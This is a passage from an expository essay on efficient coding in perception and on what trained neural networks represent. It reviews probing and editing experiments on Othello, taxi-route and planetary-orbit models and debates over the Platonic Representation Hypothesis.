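If the frog is right 75% of the time, its odds of being right are 3 to 1. Doubling the stake should square the odds to 9 to 1, or 90% accuracy, and tripling it should raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. An experimenter could use people's accuracy at one stake to estimate how much effort information takes, then test the theory at the other stakes.

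Schaffner and colleagues' experiment tests a related prediction, that people will redirect their limited precision when the cost of each mistake changes. The researchers deliberately made the average payoffs similar in the two conditions, so the experiment doesn't test whether people acquire more information when more is at stake. k did not change, which is consistent with that design.

Attention might also change a sensory code from moment to moment. *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* models a brain region that uses its current estimate of the world to predict what will come next, then sends back signals that adjust the sensory neurons to suit that prediction. If real brains do this, a frog could track flies more precisely while hunting and herons more precisely while hiding.

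### When a cost can explain any code

Critics of Bayesian models complain that researchers can always choose assumptions that make a percept look optimal. Researchers can also do this by choosing how much harm to assign to each perceptual error. Any encoding, however poor, makes no harmful errors if the confusions it makes are assumed to be harmless and all others disastrous. Showing that an animal's percepts would be optimal under some assignment of harms is therefore no evidence that selection produced them because they minimize those harms.

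Laughlin's fly illustrates this risk. For years, researchers cited its responses as a success for codes that maximize information, and Atick called the agreement clearly very good, but the reward-based code fits them even better. Schaffner and colleagues did not adjust any parameters to get that fit, but a different assumption about how contrast relates to reward would have predicted a different curve.

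Recent work on biases has a similar problem. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes earlier studies that combined efficient codes with Bayes' rule to explain shifts both toward the middle of a range and away from common values. A theory that allows both is informative only if it specifies when each should occur. Wei and Stocker's theory does this to some extent, because the frequencies of orientations in natural images determine much of the model, and it predicts different effects for noise in the picture and noise in the nervous system.

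Researchers can also set the payoffs themselves, as in the experiment with striped patches, and predict how the code will change before they measure it. Such experiments give good reason to think that people can adapt their perception to payoffs within a few hours of training. They are weaker evidence about what selection did over many generations, when nobody recorded the payoffs. For the blowfly, researchers would have to measure how well contrast predicts food where the flies feed, and how much choosing the wrong flower reduces how many offspring they have.

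## Experiments on what trained neural networks represent

Researchers who train an artificial neural network choose the payoffs that shape it, whereas nobody recorded the payoffs that shaped the blowfly's eye. They give the network examples and a score, and a training procedure adjusts its internal connections to raise the score. Afterward, they can read the network's activations, the numbers its units produce in response to an input. They can also change some of those numbers and see how the network's behavior changes.

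Training differs from natural selection in several ways. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each connection would reduce the error, whereas natural selection depends on useful mutations arising. Most of the networks described here learn to predict the next item in a sequence, so their score rewards one kind of accuracy. People also choose or create the training data. These experiments can therefore show that pressure to perform is enough to produce an accurate internal model, but not that natural selection has produced one in animals.

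### Reading and editing a game board

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They gave it no board or rules, and represented each square with an arbitrary symbol. After training on 20 million random games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memory cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data.

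The researchers tested whether the network represented the board by using a probe, a small separate program trained to predict the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% on an untrained network. The comparison is needed because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves in the activations, even if the network did not represent it.

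A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

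Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that these probes failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The network represents the board accurately but relative to that player, much as the animal in Nanay's example represents an apple's size relative to its grip.

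A network may still use a coarser representation when it learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained Othello networks to report the whole board. The reported boards often had discs of the wrong color but the same legal next moves as the real boards. In other tests, networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves, much as an interface strategy would.

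### A taxi network and its map

A neural network's ability to make legal moves in a game is weak evidence that it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions with no information about the state of the board.

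They used stricter tests on networks trained to predict the next turn of a taxi in Manhattan, given its starting point, destination and earlier turns. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random routes. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

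In one test, two different routes led to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The network passed if it allowed the same continuations after both. In another, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it considered least likely:

| Training routes | Passed the same-place test | Valid routes with forced detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|
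| Shortest | 10% | 6% |
| Nearly shortest | 5% | 4% |
| Random | 50% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street plan from the third network's routes. Some streets pointed in impossible directions or had to pass over others, and the researchers concluded that even this network was very far from having recovered the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random routes and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the network's representation of the taxi's position, changing it to an intersection one turn from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% after random edits of the same kind.

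The errors arose because the network stored its map of more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When a long ride was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakened. The pattern for another intersection could then become the strongest, and the network might try to take a street that existed only there. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Plantinga imagined false beliefs that lead to successful behavior. This network made mistakes despite having an accurate map, so success and failure can both be poor guides to whether a system's representations are accurate.

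Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so confusing them often does no harm. Early in training, the network seems to have had something like an interface, which grouped intersections by their legal turns. It added the map later, when it learned to tell the intersections in each group apart.

The other networks did not do as well. A network of the same size, trained on nearly shortest routes, passed the 90% test for only 17.1% of intersections. That figure may understate the quality of its map, because a different probe in the 2024 study correctly identified the current intersection 92% of the time on average. But the network's failures with detours suggest that its map was much less useful.

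### Ellipses or forces

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). They then retrained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet, but these predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the network's force predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas did not include distance.

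Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates in a simpler version of the task, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

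The networks learned different things depending on how many earlier positions they were given. A network given 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). A network given only two encoded the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions.

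An ellipse correctly describes a planet's path, so the first network had learned something true about the world. It had learned the facts that improved its performance on its training task, and these were less useful for answering a question about forces. Its accurate predictions showed that it had captured some real structure, but they did not show which structure it had captured.

### Do networks converge?

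In these experiments, researchers know the true board, map or law. They have no complete description of the world to compare with networks trained on photographs or ordinary text, so they compare those networks with one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

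Their main measure uses captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the 10 others that a vision network represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions with a language network, and the score is the share that appears in both sets of 10. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give a score of about 0.01. Better language models tended to match vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

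*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can inflate such scores. Some measures of overall similarity rise when networks use more numbers to represent each item, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two 12-layer networks 144 chances of a lucky match and two 48-layer networks 2,304. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs to measure the score produced by chance, then corrected for it. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbors remained.

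That agreement turned out to be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, which gave each network much closer matches to choose from. The overlap between a vision network and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision networks, or two language networks, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62. In a small collection, both kinds of network may match one car with another because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision network may find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car.

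Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with newer language models. The earlier trend, in which stronger language models agreed more closely with vision models, did not continue when strength was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. It partly continued when strength was measured by two tests of basic language skill. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

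Researchers still disagree about what the remaining similarity consists of. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging toward. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks also converge on larger-scale structure, which it measures with the tree of links that connects all the items with the shortest total length. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that about 88% of the links two networks share in such trees join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the tree mostly repeats the earlier finding.

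Neither agreement nor disagreement between networks shows whether they are accurate. The two networks that disagree about cars could both be right, since one attends to a car's pose and the other to its model. Two networks trained on images that show wolves only in snow might both wrongly represent wolves as similar to snowy fields. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that one cannot infer a single underlying reality from converging representations.

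### Comparisons with brains

Huh and colleagues also point to similarities between networks and brains. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) describes a common method, in which researchers fit a formula that predicts activity in a macaque's visual cortex from a trained vision network's activations. A good fit shows that the network contains information related to what the neurons signal. But the formula can reweight the activations freely, so the two systems may organize that information differently. They can also make different errors, such as the shifted positions found in macaque neurons but not in vision networks.

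If brains and networks are approaching the same model of reality, more capable networks should resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a test of this prediction across model size, ability and training. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) argues that such a trend would be hard to interpret until researchers know whether separately trained models of EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) learn similar representations.

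*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) tests whether a simple rotation can translate one person's brain responses to pictures into another's, even if they saw different pictures. Success would show that people arrange what they see in similar ways. Hoffman would also expect this similarity, since he thinks members of a species may share the same misleading interface.

### Varied tasks or shared data?

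Huh and colleagues suggest that networks become more alike because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Dalla Riva's theorem gives a similar reason to expect an animal with many tasks to keep more distinctions. The networks may instead agree because they learned from similar material. Koepke and colleagues say that we should expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both may reflect what people find worth noticing.

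The best evidence that tasks matter comes from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which trained networks on different tasks involving the same world map. Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one, even when the pairs of tasks had nothing in common. The single-task networks shared the same map and performed about as well on their own tasks, so neither the shared map nor better performance explains the difference. The layout of the map was visible in the activations of a network trained on seven tasks, but the extra tasks may have made the network's representation of the map easier to read without making it more accurate.

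The taxi networks also suggest that varied demands help, since training on random routes produced a much better map than training on nearly shortest ones. But the set of random routes was almost three times as large, and the task was the same for both sets, to predict the next turn. Othello networks trained on random games likewise represented the board more accurately than those trained on championship games, but they learned from about 20 million games rather than roughly 110,000.

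Varied demands therefore probably lead to more detailed internal models, at least in small worlds where researchers can check them. For large vision and language networks, shared data explains the coarse agreement between their representations at least as well as varied demands do. A better test would give networks the same amount of data about a known world, vary only the number of tasks, and measure how many of the world's real distinctions each network keeps and uses.
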